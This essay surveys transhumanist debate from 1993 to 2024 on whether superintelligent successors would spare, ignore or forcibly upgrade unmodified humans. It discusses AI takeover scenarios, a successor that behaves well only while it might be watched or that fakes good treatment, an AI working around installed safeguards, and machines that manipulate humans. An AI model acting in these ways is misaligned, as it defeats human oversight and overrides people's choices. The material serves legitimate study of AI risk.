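# Whether posthuman successors would leave unmodified humans alone or upgrade them like children

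## What the question asks and where it arose

Transhumanist writers use "posthuman" to mean a being whose mental or physical capacities greatly exceed those of any present human. A posthuman might begin as an ordinary person and change by degrees, or it might be an artificial intelligence from the start. Since the early 1990s, people who expect such beings to exist have argued over what would happen to humans who remained unmodified. Posthumans might ignore these humans, offer them the same powers and accept a refusal, or improve them even if they refused, as parents make an unwilling child take medicine.

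Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a young writer on artificial intelligence, stated the problem compactly in *Singularity Analysis* (1998), a set of what he called educated guesses about life after the arrival of superintelligence, meaning minds far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. He thought only three real questions about the motives of such minds needed an answer. Do they still care about efficiency, and so need the atoms people are made of? Do they consider humans valuable? If they do, would they "force-upgrade" us, that is, turn us into beings like themselves without our consent? He then considered the possible combinations of answers.

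| Do they need atoms or efficiency? | Do they value humans? | Would they force an upgrade? | Outcome for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Does not arise | Death |
| Yes | Yes | Not specified | They become superintelligences or stay human forever, whichever is more efficient; perhaps only the "valuable" part of them remains |
| Not specified | Yes | Yes | They become superintelligences |
| Not specified | Yes | No | They live on in "Permutation City" until they "grow up" |
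| No | No | Does not arise | They probably get all the capacity they want, on the theory that this encourages more singularities; otherwise they keep their atoms and nobody bothers them |

The lines of the table overlap, because a superintelligence that values humans, wants efficiency and is willing to use force fits two of them. Under one line, it turns its humans into superintelligences, while under the other it does so only if that takes fewer resources than the alternative. The natural way to resolve this is to read the two lines about forced upgrades as covering only superintelligences with resources to spare. On that reading, a human's refusal matters only to a superintelligence of that kind. Yudkowsky did not spell out this reading.

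A superintelligence that needs nothing and cares about nobody might leave humans alone because they do not interest it, while one that values them might do so because it is unwilling to force an upgrade on them. But the second kind of restraint still looks ahead to an upgrade, since the humans stay only "until we grow up", so waiting differs from forcing mainly in who decides and when. *Permutation City* is Greg Egan's novel about people who live as software in simulated worlds. If Yudkowsky meant the reference literally, then even the outcome without a forced upgrade requires somebody to have already moved everyone into a computer.

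He did not argue for any of these outcomes and concluded that he had no idea. He reported "excellent arguments" on both sides of all three questions, said they changed from month to month, and declined to list them.

### The singularity and those who stay behind

Yudkowsky was responding to an online discussion of an idea that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had popularized. In *Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Smarter minds would speed up progress, including the creation of still smarter minds, with each round faster than the last. Vinge called this runaway process the singularity because our old models of the world would stop working at that point. He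 called the period after it the Posthuman era.

Vinge saw several ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. Links between people and machines might grow so close that the users themselves counted as superhuman, and biology might improve the brain directly. The route could matter a good deal to people who remain unmodified. Successors who had once been human would know what being human was like, and Vinge hoped that knowledge of their roots would temper whatever injustice occurred, but he was not sure it would. He warned that amplifying the intelligence of individuals "creates a rather sinister elite" with millions of years of evolved competitiveness behind it, whereas a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder.

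His list of bad outcomes began with extinction, which he did not think was the most frightening. He asked readers to consider the different ways humans relate to animals. A posthuman world would still have uses for minds of roughly human ability, some of them as components that only processed signals.

Vinge's best case includes people who decline to change. He imagined that we could tailor the singularity and attain our most extravagant hopes. Humans would then become their own successors, and for "those who remained unaltered, the goal would be benign treatment", which might go as far as making them appear to be the masters of godlike slaves. He was expressing a wish, on the assumption that people get to choose, and he offered no mechanism to secure it. The wish also covered only how unaltered people would be treated. If they merely appeared to be masters, they would have no say in anything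 that matters, however comfortable they were.

Vinge then undercut this idea himself. He thought a mind that stays at the same capacity cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble a repeating tape loop more than a person. To last, it has to grow, and he asked what fellow-feeling it could have with the soul it used to be once it had grown enough. On this view, immortality without change loses much of its appeal for unaltered humans, and the successors whose memory of being human was supposed to make them kind may stop caring about their human past.

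Transhumanists set out to pursue these possibilities. In *The Philosophy of Transhumanism*, Max More repeats his 1990 definition of transhumanism as philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life beyond its human form through science and technology. Transhumanists also discussed uploading, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), drafting answers for a transhumanist list of frequently asked questions, described as the hypothetical transfer of a mind from a biological brain to a computer. A scan would capture the brain's synaptic structure, and the computer would then run the same computations. The idea appeals most to those who think a person is essentially information, in the form of memories, values, attitudes and emotions. Others may think that the person dies and only a copy remains. Uploading is therefore an upgrade that people might refuse, even if it adds nothing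 to their intelligence, and Yudkowsky allowed that some "nervous races" might not want it "even to identical forms".

Much of the argument took place on the mailing list of the Extropians, the transhumanist circle around More. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, the group stood out for combining radical technological optimism with libertarian politics. Insiders disputed the libertarian label. In *Re: History of Transhumanism and Extropy*, Bostrom (1997) apologised for having written that extropianism was transhumanism plus something like anarcho-capitalism, after More objected that the group's principles had never included libertarianism as a defining idea. Still, given the group's libertarian reputation, it is surprising that Yudkowsky treated forced improvement as an open question there.

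### Neighbour, protected population, pet, child, equal

"Leave them alone" and "upgrade them" describe what a successor does but indicate little about its attitude toward unmodified humans. The comparison with children is a claim about that attitude.

Posthuman successors might treat unmodified humans as neighbours they ignore, neither helping nor harming them except by accident. Yudkowsky included this possibility in a list of reasons why superintelligences might not interfere with us. Humans in this position would have full control of their lives but no protection if, for example, a successor needed their land.

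A protected population has a guardian who wants the group to continue and sets resources aside for it. Bostrom (1998), in a post to the list that December, took this position on people who refuse to upload. He wrote that they might be an inefficient use of resources, but that the universe has enough to support a few of them: "Let's be generous." Members of such a population may have wide freedom, but their only guarantee is the guardian's continued generosity.

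Pets receive affection and usually good care. But the owner's interests come first, the owner decides where the animal lives and whether it breeds, and nobody expects it to become an owner. Vinge's stay-behinds, who are soothed with the appearance of being masters, are uncomfortably close to pets.

An equal keeps the final say over their own body and life and shares in common decisions, however wide the gap in ability. In his post, Bostrom also suggested a rule of this kind, under which democratic decisions by humans or their descendants could overrule the other laws that a superintelligence follows.

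The child differs from all of these because it combines three features. It has full moral status, meaning that its pain and its future count as much as an adult's. It has only limited authority over its own life, so a parent may have it vaccinated or send it to school over its protests. And everyone expects it to become an adult, when the parent's authority will end. A child without full moral status would be something like a pet, one with full authority over its own life would be an equal, and one never expected to become an adult would be a permanent ward.

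Yudkowsky's phrase about growing up draws on the last of these features, where the comparison is weakest. An ordinary forty-year-old is already grown up by human standards. The adulthood in question is posthumanity, which no human has reached and which does not arrive by itself as puberty does, so somebody has to supply it. It is also not obvious that such a person lacks authority over their own life just because a much cleverer being has appeared, although the philosopher Daniel Wikler has asked whether a large enough gap in ability would remove that authority.

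Philosophers usually call it paternalism when someone treats an adult the way a parent treats a child, interfering with the person's choices or body, without consent, for that person's own good. A superintelligence that upgrades people without their consent because it thinks their lives are cramped and short is being paternalistic, even if it is right about their lives. If it upgrades them because uploaded minds take up less matter, it is not being paternalistic, since it acts for its own convenience.

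Paternalism can also mean keeping people as they are, which neither upgrades them nor leaves them alone. Yudkowsky (1998), arguing with Bostrom in December, imagined a machine whose designers had told it to place a large value on human survival and had defined "human" too rigidly. It would keep people alive for googolplexes of years and forbid them to upload or even to relieve their boredom.

### From confidence to doubt, 1996 to 1998

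Two years earlier, Yudkowsky had no doubts. He entered the debate in November 1996 with *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (Yudkowsky, 1996), which announced a web page whose "Interim Meaning Of Life" was to get to the singularity as fast as possible. When challenged two weeks later to justify his trust in the superintelligences, which he called Powers, he replied in *Re: Singularity-worship* (Yudkowsky, 1996) that they "will be ethical and they won't knock us off".

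Yudkowsky's argument for this started from human goals, most of which serve some further goal. A person crosses the room to get a tissue, and wants the tissue to stop an itch. The chain ends in drives that evolution produced or in things the person's upbringing supplied, neither of which has any justification of its own. A goal that did justify itself would be the Meaning of Life, which Yudkowsky likened to a First Cause and expected to hold for every observer. He argued that a Power would automatically question all its goals, and that any mind that did so must eventually form the idea of such a goal. If that idea could override the drives the Power's builders had installed, the Power would be ethical.

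Even then, he acknowledged a gap in this reassurance. He held that the Powers would know if human lives had objective meaning, but that if they had none, he did not care, ethically speaking, whether the Powers ground us up for spare atoms. His confidence in survival depended on his belief that human lives do have meaning, and he said that part of his case for that was unpublished.

The argument implied that if reason makes a Power ethical, fixed instructions can only get in the way. When another list member suggested permanently building certain values into a new Power, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Re: Trans- vs. Non-human*, replied in capital letters that this thinking was the greatest known danger to humanity. He argued that a Power with an unerasable command to protect humans would be emotionally stunted. It would try to work around the command, would probably succeed, and might then turn on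 the people who had imposed it. If the command held, he expected a well-meaning dictatorship that nobody could challenge and that squashed all creativity.

Yudkowsky had at first believed that the Powers would be ethical, and that ethical Powers would keep him alive and upgrade him to be one of them. By September 1998, he doubted the second belief. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) was still sure that the Powers would be ethical, but "no longer sure that this precludes taking us apart for spare atoms", since simple efficiency might require it. He also admitted that his earlier picture had matched his own wishes suspiciously well. In *Singularity Analysis*, he likewise admitted that he had promised ethical Powers without any idea what "ethical" meant.

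This explains the structure of the 1998 table. A writer who equates ethical with friendly doesn't need to ask whether superintelligences want our atoms. If the two can differ, a perfectly moral superintelligence might choose to kill humans, preserve them or forcibly improve them, and Yudkowsky said he was willing to accept any of these outcomes. He continued to recommend the singularity, and wrote that his dedication to it hardly changed as the probabilities varied between 0% and 90%.

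### Prediction, ethics and design

Bostrom thought this was asking too much of people. His exchange with Yudkowsky in December 1998 separates three questions that Yudkowsky had combined in his theory: what successors will do with unmodified humans, what they ought to do, and what the engineers building them should aim for.

Yudkowsky thought at the time that answering the ethical question settled the other two. He argued that if some course is objectively right, superintelligences will recognize and follow it, so designers should build a machine that looks for correct answers rather than one given a chosen set of them. He saw about a 1% chance that constraints built into an AI could bring people to "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. He thought that making sure superintelligences were kind to humans and allowed them to upload would be immoral, as bad as torturing children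 to death. He also doubted that a gentler path, such as raising everybody's intelligence in step, would spare those who refuse. He expected that "the Amish will go kicking and screaming", so that plan would also involve coercion.

Bostrom granted that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise what is good, but argued that it might not be motivated to act on it, as clever and wicked humans show. He therefore wanted designers to define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and on our "gradual metamorphoses into posthumans", and to give the superintelligence a strong desire to live by it. He would put a premium on human survival even if that were slightly immoral, "simply because we want to survive". For readers who disliked that argument, he added that human life might turn out to have great moral value, so protecting it is a small sacrifice to guard against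 a catastrophe.

I find no sign that either man persuaded the other that month, but by February 1999 the distance had shrunk a little.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky had agreed to disagree about human survival when Bostrom proposed a compromise. Superintelligences would start with respect for human rights as a value, and could revise it once they were wise enough to know what they were doing. He compared this to not letting a small child experiment with dangerous drugs, with the young machine as the child and humans as the adults. In *Re: FAQ Additions (Posthuman mind control)*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he would be happy with that as an outcome of the debate, though he worried that the installed goals would clash with goals the machine worked out for itself.

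He still believed that it would work some out, even from a blank slate, and gave a derivation. Let *p* be the probability that at least one goal has real value. If none does, every option is worth the same, so the expected advantage of action A over action B is

*p* × (advantage of A if some goal has value) + (1 − *p*) × 0.

The second term is zero, so as long as *p* is above zero, the machine ranks its options exactly as it would if it were certain that something matters. It can then start looking for what matters.

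The arithmetic is fine, but it assumes that the second term is zero for everyone. In *That Tiny Note of Discord* Yudkowsky recalls an objection that occurred to him in 2000, that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life has no objective meaning. For them the second term is not zero, so they have good reason to oppose a project that treats it as zero. He began to ask how to program a fallback morality into a machine, in case superintelligences do not derive motives from pure logic. He had already taken a smaller step in March 1999, when *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (Yudkowsky, 1999) separated his design for an AI's goals from the idea of objective morality. By 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he was treating benevolence as something designers have to build.

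Yudkowsky abandoned several premises of the 1998 text in the process. *Singularity Analysis* had held that questions of morality are questions of truth, and that rational goals would displace arbitrary ones as a mind grew. Yudkowsky had given an 85% chance that there is a point beyond which this becomes certain, and had called it "totally improbable" that goals programmed by humans would last. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he traced the mistake to imagining "should" as a pure compelling force that any mind would have to obey once it derived a "should". He had also assumed, without noticing, that whatever compels an arbitrary mind is what humans mean by "right". He rejected the cancelling argument too, because it would work equally well if everything were worth 100 instead of nothing.

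The three questions do not need any of those premises, but the nature of their answers does change. If a superintelligence keeps the goals it starts with, whether it values humans and whether it would upgrade them against their will depend partly on the goals its makers gave it.

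## The case that successors would leave humans alone without any goodwill

A successor whose makers gave it no concern for humans might still leave unmodified humans alone. It might go somewhere else, or need nothing that humans use. It might fear a stronger party that disapproves of successors mistreating their makers, spare Earth because it would give up almost nothing by doing so, or live under laws that happen to protect humans too. Anyone who doubts that engineers can build kindness into a machine has reason to hope that one of these possibilities is true.

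### Departure and separate niches

*Singularity Analysis* lists sixteen reasons why superintelligences might not interfere with us, which Yudkowsky called "Zone Barriers". The name recalls a novel in which Vinge kept ordinary people and godlike minds in one story by making the highest kinds of thought possible only at the fringes of the galaxy. Yudkowsky compiled the list partly with such novels in mind. He rated the entries in words instead of numbers, and none scored higher than "moderate probability". The table gives the entries most relevant to indifferent successors, with one appeal to principle for contrast.

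| Barrier | Why superintelligences would not interfere | Yudkowsky's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Our universe suits them badly and is easy to leave | Moderate probability |
| Life is meaningless | They become certain that no goal has any value, and go inert | Moderate probability |
| Mortal/Singularity Compact | They give their makers a tiny share of capacity, in case somebody checks | Low probability |
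| Embrace of Tides | As they mature, they prefer to live near strong gravity, far from us | Slightly plausible |
| Conflicts between Powers | Rivals block one another's attempts to steer Earth | Very slightly plausible |
| In silence and quiet | Wisdom brings a principle of helping only those who ask | Not plausible |
| Non-competing niches | They live on resources that humans do not use | None of its own; part of "leakage" and "in silence and quiet" |

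One of the two moderate entries, that a superintelligence would shut down on learning that nothing has value, is less convincing now. It requires the superintelligence's goals to depend on some objective truth, a premise Yudkowsky later gave up.

Leakage does not need that premise, but physics would have to make our universe both a poor home for superintelligences and easy to leave. If it is easy to leave but still useful, a successor can send part of itself away and mine the solar system with the rest. Nobody knows of any way out of the universe, so "moderate" looks generous. Every successor would also have to leave. The people left behind would still know how to build a superintelligence and would presumably build another, and a single one that stayed would be enough to end the arrangement. Departure would also harm people who had come to depend on the superintelligence that left. Yudkowsky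 suggested to writers who wanted a threat in their paradise that the superintelligences maintaining it might suddenly leak away, leaving everyone else to fight over a disintegrating world.

Bostrom suggested that superintelligences might share Earth with us in a separate niche if they ran on something we have no use for, as two species can share a forest if they eat different things. Yudkowsky thought that superintelligences that cared about humanity would remake the world accordingly, while indifferent ones would ignore us, which for humans would be much the same as if they had left. In this case, a person who wants to be left alone should hope for indifference, because only a successor with some interest in humans has a motive to change them. Yudkowsky could not see how superintelligences would come to live among us as polite helpers, except under some form of the Compact. Even then, he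 saw a problem in the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no trace of older civilisations. If their superintelligences commonly stayed around, somebody should have noticed one.

### Moravec's emigrants

In *The Age of Robots*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1993) described a departure within this universe. He expected robots with general human competence between 2030 and 2040. Automated companies would then take over all the work. Humans would live on the taxes these companies paid, and only humans would vote. Moravec wanted to build something like the whole body of corporate law into the companies' motives, including anti-trust clauses to split any company that grew too large and "police" clauses to make law-abiding companies act together to suppress an outlaw.

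Economic pressure would then move the dangerous work into space. Taxes would make large, risky facilities on Earth expensive, while competition for increasingly jaded human customers would require ever bigger research projects. Machines do well in space, with its vacuum and plentiful sunlight, and a small "seed" colony on an asteroid could build almost anything from local material.

Moravec proposed that people who wanted to become machines would have to leave Earth too. Those who stayed could improve their health, looks, intelligence and lifespan "within broad human bounds". Anyone who wanted more would give up legal standing as a human, including police protection, income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would get a severance payment large enough for a comfortable homestead in space, and complete freedom once there. He thought voters might also allow one copy of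 an emigrant to remain, "psychologically modified to prefer staying".

In Moravec's scheme, humans send their successors away. The machines that remain on Earth serve people because people designed them to enjoy it, but even they don't quite leave people alone. Moravec expected them to study their customers' minds and manipulate them with cues and nudges, "like adults redirecting toddlers". The beings without installed goodwill are in space. Moravec called them Exes, and they are former humans and research divisions whose parent companies have gone bankrupt. The former humans would be under no mandatory law from the start. The research divisions would keep their old laws, but these would matter less and less as the divisions redesigned themselves without human voters to direct them.

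Moravec did not expect Earth to stay a sanctuary. In 1993 he warned that humans who waited too long to emigrate might routinely be eaten by Exes that had been growing for longer, unless they negotiated good terms for their own absorption. *Superhumanism* (1995), by the journalist Charles Platt, reports what Moravec told him would happen to the people who never left. Moravec thought the machines in space would soon outstrip those on Earth, convert the materials around them into more machinery, and spread back toward the planet. He did not think humanity would last long after that, though he believed "the takeover will be swift and painless".

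The size of space is less reassuring if successors grow exponentially. The asteroid belt contains roughly a 2,500th of Earth's mass, so after using it up, machines would need only eleven or twelve more doublings before they required as much matter as Earth contains. They might find it elsewhere, but Earth is close. Moravec wrote in 1993 that superintelligence could grow for a very long time before making the barest mark on the galaxy. That may be true, but it is little comfort to humans, who live near where the growth would begin.

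Moravec was cheerful about this because he regarded the machines as our children, and thought their arrival no more meant our extinction than a new generation means the extinction of its parents. He also expected them to be curious about their origins and to have enough computing power to reconstruct our whole civilisation in simulation easily. When Platt asked about the rights of people who don't love progress, Moravec said they would get used to it. He added that nobody would force it on them, since people would choose to buy better and better robots.

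Moravec had described the simulations in more detail in *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), the year before *The Age of Robots*. He argued that if vast minds spent even a minute fraction of their energy thinking about the human past, they would replay our entire history many times and in many variations, some accurate and others "artistically enhanced". He thought simulated people would be as alive there as anywhere. But they would exist because of a curiosity they could not influence, in whichever version of history the vast minds preferred.

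Moravec imagined uploaded people trying to live among the machines as independent traders, paying for memory and computing time in a market where artificial minds did everything more cheaply. A human mind running inside a simulated body would be like someone in a deep-diving suit plodding among dolphins. To cut costs, it would drop the simulated body first, then the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, and then replace its innermost processes with programs bought from the AIs. He thought the result might be wonderful but could no longer be called human. In this story, uploaded people stop being human because remaining human is too expensive, even though no one forces an upgrade on them or wishes humans ill.

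### The Mortal/Singularity Compact

A successor that has not left and could use our resources needs some other reason to hold back. In Yudkowsky's Compact, that reason is selfish. Superintelligences everywhere donate a quintillionth (10⁻¹⁸) of their available capacity to the race that created them, because about one race in a quintillion can verify how past superintelligences behaved before it creates its own. Yudkowsky did not explain what happens after a race checks. Presumably, a race that discovers that superintelligences destroy their makers refuses to build one, and the existing superintelligences lose something they want. In a harsher version, a stronger party punishes superintelligences that gave nothing.

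Let *V* be the successor's capacity and *c* the share it gives to its makers. Let *p* be the chance that a stronger party checks, and *L* the loss that this party imposes on a successor that gave nothing. A successor that gives keeps *V* − *cV*. One that doesn't can expect to keep *V* − *pL*. Giving therefore pays if

*pL* > *cV*.

Yudkowsky's figures make both *c* and *p* equal to a quintillionth. A successor cannot lose more capacity than it has, so *L* is at most *V*. Even if the penalty is the loss of everything, the successor only breaks even by making the gift. If the penalty is half of everything, the gift uses twice as much capacity as the expected loss it prevents. A calculating successor would therefore give up at most a quintillionth of its capacity in response to this threat, and would try to give less.

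The answer depends heavily on *p*. If the chance of a check were one in a trillion and the penalty were losing everything, the expected loss would be a million times larger than the gift. A successor that fears ruin more than it values extra capacity would also make the gift, even at Yudkowsky's figures. Nobody knows how to estimate *p*. Yudkowsky's list includes one possible source of a check, which he rated "slightly plausible": our world might be a simulation, perhaps run by mortals to find out whether transhumans can be trusted. Moravec thought that our present experience is almost certainly a replay of some kind. A successor that agreed with him would put the chance that someone is watching far above one in a quintillion.

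Being watched protects humans only if the watcher cares about them, though. Some powerful observer might instead punish successors that waste capacity on their makers. If the chance of that is *q*, and the penalty is the same, giving is worthwhile only if (*p* − *q*)*L* > *cV*, and when *p* and *q* are equal, the threats cancel. Pascal's wager has the same weakness, since a rival god might punish the worship that the first one rewards. Defending the Compact therefore requires some reason to think that checkers who reward giving to makers are more common than those who punish it. Yudkowsky offers one, because in his version the races doing the checking are makers themselves, or soon will be. The checkers must also be hard to fool, since a successor that could convincingly fake good treatment of humans might do that instead.

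*Epistle to the Successor* is an open letter asking a future AI to spare humanity and the ecological conditions humans need to survive. It offers reasons why an AI might see this as in its own best interests, in the hope that they end up in training data, and describes the attempt as likely quixotic.

If a successor did give humans a quintillionth of the solar system's resources, they would have room to store many people but relatively little energy. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec estimates that a person and their immediate surroundings amount to about 10¹⁸ bits, and that the solar system has about 10⁵⁶ atoms. At his figure of a hundred atoms per bit, the solar system could store 10⁵⁴ bits. A quintillionth of that is 10³⁶ bits, enough to store a quintillion people. But a quintillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 megawatts, roughly what a modest power station produces. Earth receives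 some 450 million times as much.

So a successor confined to one solar system could honour the Compact by storing everyone as software but not, at this rate, by keeping the planet warm. Yudkowsky gave "Permutation City" as the result, which is consistent with this. In his account, the arrangement ends when a human becomes intelligent enough to see whether human life has meaning. If it does, the human may join the superintelligences, because the Compact guarantees free choice; if not, he expected the human to commit suicide. Neither case covers people who simply want to go on living in their own bodies on Earth.

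### Treating inferiors as one hopes to be treated

I. J. Good, the mathematician who predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, had an older and more generous version of the same thought. Vinge (1993) paraphrased Good's "Meta-Golden Rule" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* as "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." The attribution is shaky because Vinge clearly remembered hearing of the rule sometime in the 1960s but could not find a source, and he asked readers for help in his bibliography. The version of his essay in *Whole Earth Review* omits the rule.

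Vinge called the idea wonderful and paradoxical, and said that most of his friends didn't believe it because "the game-theoretic payoff is so hard to articulate". The ordinary golden rule often benefits those who follow it because a neighbour can return a favour or retaliate, but a rabbit can't do either. And if I spare the rabbit, that gives my own superiors no reason to spare me unless they are watching and have decided to make their treatment of me depend on it.

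The Compact tries to supply the missing payoff by giving the superior a chance to watch and a penalty to impose. But punishing takes resources, so the superior needs its own reason to do it, which might be that it has a superior too. A being that knows it is at the top has no reason to enforce the rule because it has nothing to fear. The being just below can then ignore the rule, and so on down to us. Uncertainty prevents this. As long as no successor can be sure that nothing stronger exists, each has some reason to behave, though by the calculation above that reason may be very weak.

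Vinge also thought that if we managed to follow the rule ourselves, that might be evidence of how plausible such kindness is in this universe. Humans who treat animals well show that at least one kind of mind treats weaker beings well without getting anything in return, though this doesn't cause successors to treat humans well. Judging by how people treat most animals, the evidence so far isn't encouraging.

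Even a successor that follows the rule has to decide what to do about unmodified humans, and under the rule that depends only on how it would want its own superiors to treat it. A successor that would resent interference leaves humans alone, while one that would love to be raised to a higher level raises them. Vinge, imagining a world full of benevolent gods, said that one of his wishes might be to become one of them. A being with that wish could follow the rule and still upgrade everybody on Earth. Successors may well have such wishes, since many of them will have become what they are by welcoming one enhancement after another.

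The rule could also be read more abstractly. Perhaps the successor wants its superiors to respect its answer, whatever it is, and so should respect ours. But then it respects refusals only because it likes to be asked, and another successor might prefer superiors who know better than it does. The ordinary golden rule has the same problem. *Golden Rule introduction* points out that people sometimes want to be treated in ways that don't match their own considered judgment. A successor could easily decide that a human's refusal is such a case.

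Writers on extraterrestrials had considered the same choice. *Xenology*, a study of alien life and civilisation, asks whether unequal civilisations should stay in quarantine from one another. It quotes the anthropologist Magoroh Maruyama, who thought it entirely wrong to assume that a culture is perfect and should not be disturbed just because it took thousands of years to evolve, since all cultures change. It then considers replacing the ban on interference with the golden rule, which would allow the stronger side to help but also let it decide what counts as help.

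### What it costs to spare Earth

Perhaps a successor doesn't need a threat or a rule if sparing humans is cheap enough. The usual form of this argument concerns sunlight, and the relevant number is easy to derive. At Earth's distance *d* from the Sun, sunlight has spread over a sphere of area 4π*d*². Earth, with radius *R*, blocks a disc of area π*R*². Its share of the light is therefore

π*R*² / 4π*d*² = (*R* / 2*d*)² = (6,371 km / 299,200,000 km)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰,

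or about 4.5 parts in ten billion. A successor might build a Dyson shell, a hypothetical structure around a star that captures all its light. If it left a gap for Earth, it would give up less than a billionth of its income.

Some people who favour rapid AI development claim that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky answered them in a 2024 post, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) republished that year as *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He pointed out that Bernard Arnault has $170 billion, and that $77.18 is the same fraction of that fortune as Earth's share of the Sun's light. Arnault would hardly miss $77.18, but he still won't send it to you. Yudkowsky compared hoping to trade with superintelligences for sunlight to planning to get the $77 from Arnault.

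The comparison is a little unfair to Arnault, because giving $77 to everyone who could ask on the same grounds would cost him more than $600 billion. He therefore has a good reason to refuse, which a successor facing a single inhabited planet would lack. Yudkowsky's point still holds without the comparison. An agent acts when it expects to gain more than it gives up. If it gives up very little, it needs to gain very little, but a successor that gains nothing from human survival would still lose 4.5 parts in ten billion by sparing humans. The small size of the loss can tip the balance only for a successor that already has some motive to spare them, such as caring about them slightly.

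His conclusion was conditional in this way. A commenter on the discussion forum LessWrong, where the post was titled *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, singled out the sentence saying that superintelligences will not spare the light if "they don't care about you". The argument leaves open whether they will care, but it implies that the answer matters despite the vastness of space.

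A successor may also want the Sun for its mass rather than its light. *On Eating the Sun* describes the Sun as the most "nutritious" object reasonably close to us, because it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and the theoretical limit on a computer's speed rises with the energy locked up in its mass. A successor that took the Sun apart for this reason would leave no sunlight to let through a gap to Earth. It could still light Earth artificially. If it can turn matter fully into energy, supplying Earth's present sunlight for a billion years would use about three parts in a hundred trillion of the Sun's mass, an even smaller sacrifice than leaving the gap. But someone would have to build the light source and keep it running all that time. People on Earth would then depend on a service, and a successor that merely ignored them would let them freeze.

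### Hanson's case for law

In the sunlight argument, the successor owns the light and humans have to ask for it. The economist Robin Hanson started from different assumptions in *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post that compared humans living among vastly more capable robots to people choosing a foreign country to retire to. Such people have few skills to sell. They want low prices and safety from robbery, and would be unlikely to choose a country by surveying its inhabitants' values. Hanson concluded that sharing a law acceptable to both robots and humans matters more than robots having the right values. If the robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law that protects human property, people could live comfortably on their savings, however strange the world the robots build.

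On this view, Earth's sunlight could legally belong to the people of Earth, and a successor would leave it alone for the same reason it leaves another successor's asteroid alone. This requires no affection for humans. It also makes the designers' job easier, because law lets beings with very different aims live together, and outsiders can check whether someone obeys the law more easily than they can check what someone values. The arrangement also favours leaving people as they are, since under anything like present law, rewiring an adult's brain against their will is assault, even if it makes them much smarter.

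The main objection is that successors could keep the law among themselves but stop applying it to humans. European settlers in the Americas honoured contracts with one another while taking land from the people who already lived there. Successors could likewise keep property rights but decide that minds below a certain level cannot own anything, and those minds could do nothing about it. Such a change might come about without anyone planning it, as with Moravec's Exes, whose inherited laws fade once no human voter can revise them.

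Concern for reputation might deter successors from robbing humans, but only if other successors saw humans as like themselves in some relevant way. Moravec thought that reputation would be "a ponderous force" among immortals who remember everyone they have dealt with, and that trustworthy beings would find partners more easily than cheats. A successor that robs its own creators may therefore look like a bad partner. But people who eat pigs are still trusted to repay their debts, because few people think that how someone treats pigs predicts how they treat other people.

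Whether successors would leave humans alone without any goodwill might depend on who else is around. If unmodified humans share the world with slightly enhanced people, uploads, elderly robots and others, up to the most powerful minds, there is no obvious place to draw the line between those whose property is safe and those whose property can be taken. Everyone near the bottom has reason to fear being next, so many of them would defend human property to protect their own. If a wide gap separates humans from everyone else, the strong can agree on where to draw the line without threatening one another. And if there is only one successor, with no rivals, it has no one it needs to keep peace with, so Hanson's argument doesn't apply.

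Even if the law still covered humans, it might not let them refuse an upgrade. Courts already appoint guardians for adults who cannot make their own decisions, and a law-abiding successor could ask a court to find that every unmodified human is in that position.

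## The case for changing humans only with their consent

If the law protects people only while a court finds them competent, a court can end that protection. People who want to stay as they are would be safer if successors also accepted a rule that they may offer an upgrade, explain it and repeat the offer, but never impose it. Transhumanists adopted a similar rule for dealing with other people before anyone had worked out how to build it into a machine.

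### A rule for would-be posthumans

In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) made self-direction one of the movement's seven principles. Each person decides whether and how to change, takes responsibility for the result, and must respect the same freedom in others. He rejected coercion for "the paternalistic protection of the individual" as firmly as coercion for the good of society. Extropians could try to improve other people by example or argument, but he ruled out manipulation and force.

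More argued partly that no group of experts can understand and control a society of "individuals like themselves", so people do better by trying many arrangements at once. This argument is much weaker against a superintelligence, which is unlike the individuals it would manage and may understand them very well. More also thought that compulsion harms the people it is meant to help, because it weakens the link between their choices and what happens to them. This keeps them ignorant and destroys their responsibility for their own lives. A cleverer ruler doesn't solve that problem, and may make it worse by correcting every mistake before anyone can learn from it. But a successor could reply that it wants to interfere only once, and that the person will choose and learn much better afterwards.

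Max More was writing for people who saw humanity as a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence. Someone who believes this can still leave others unmodified, but only if he puts their right to decide above his own opinion of what they decide. A posthuman who used to be an Extropian might keep respecting that right out of habit, but a machine that was never an Extropian would not have the habit.

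Bostrom (2003), in *The Transhumanist FAQ*, wrote that transhumanists want a world where people may be enhanced or remain unenhanced, and where others respect either choice. He thought it regrettable that anyone would choose to die when they could go on living in good health, and he considered philosophies that recommend death dangerous, but he held that others must respect even that choice. Anyone who accepts this can hardly justify overruling a person who refuses only a better memory.

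One of Bostrom's reasons for this rule is that, in practice, competent adults are usually the best judges of what is good for them. That may be true when the alternative is another human deciding, but a successor could turn out to judge what is good for a person better than that person can. Bostrom also valued autonomy, which he defined as the ability and right of individuals to plan and choose their own lives. That right doesn't depend on choosing well, so it is the better basis for a rule meant to bind superintelligences.

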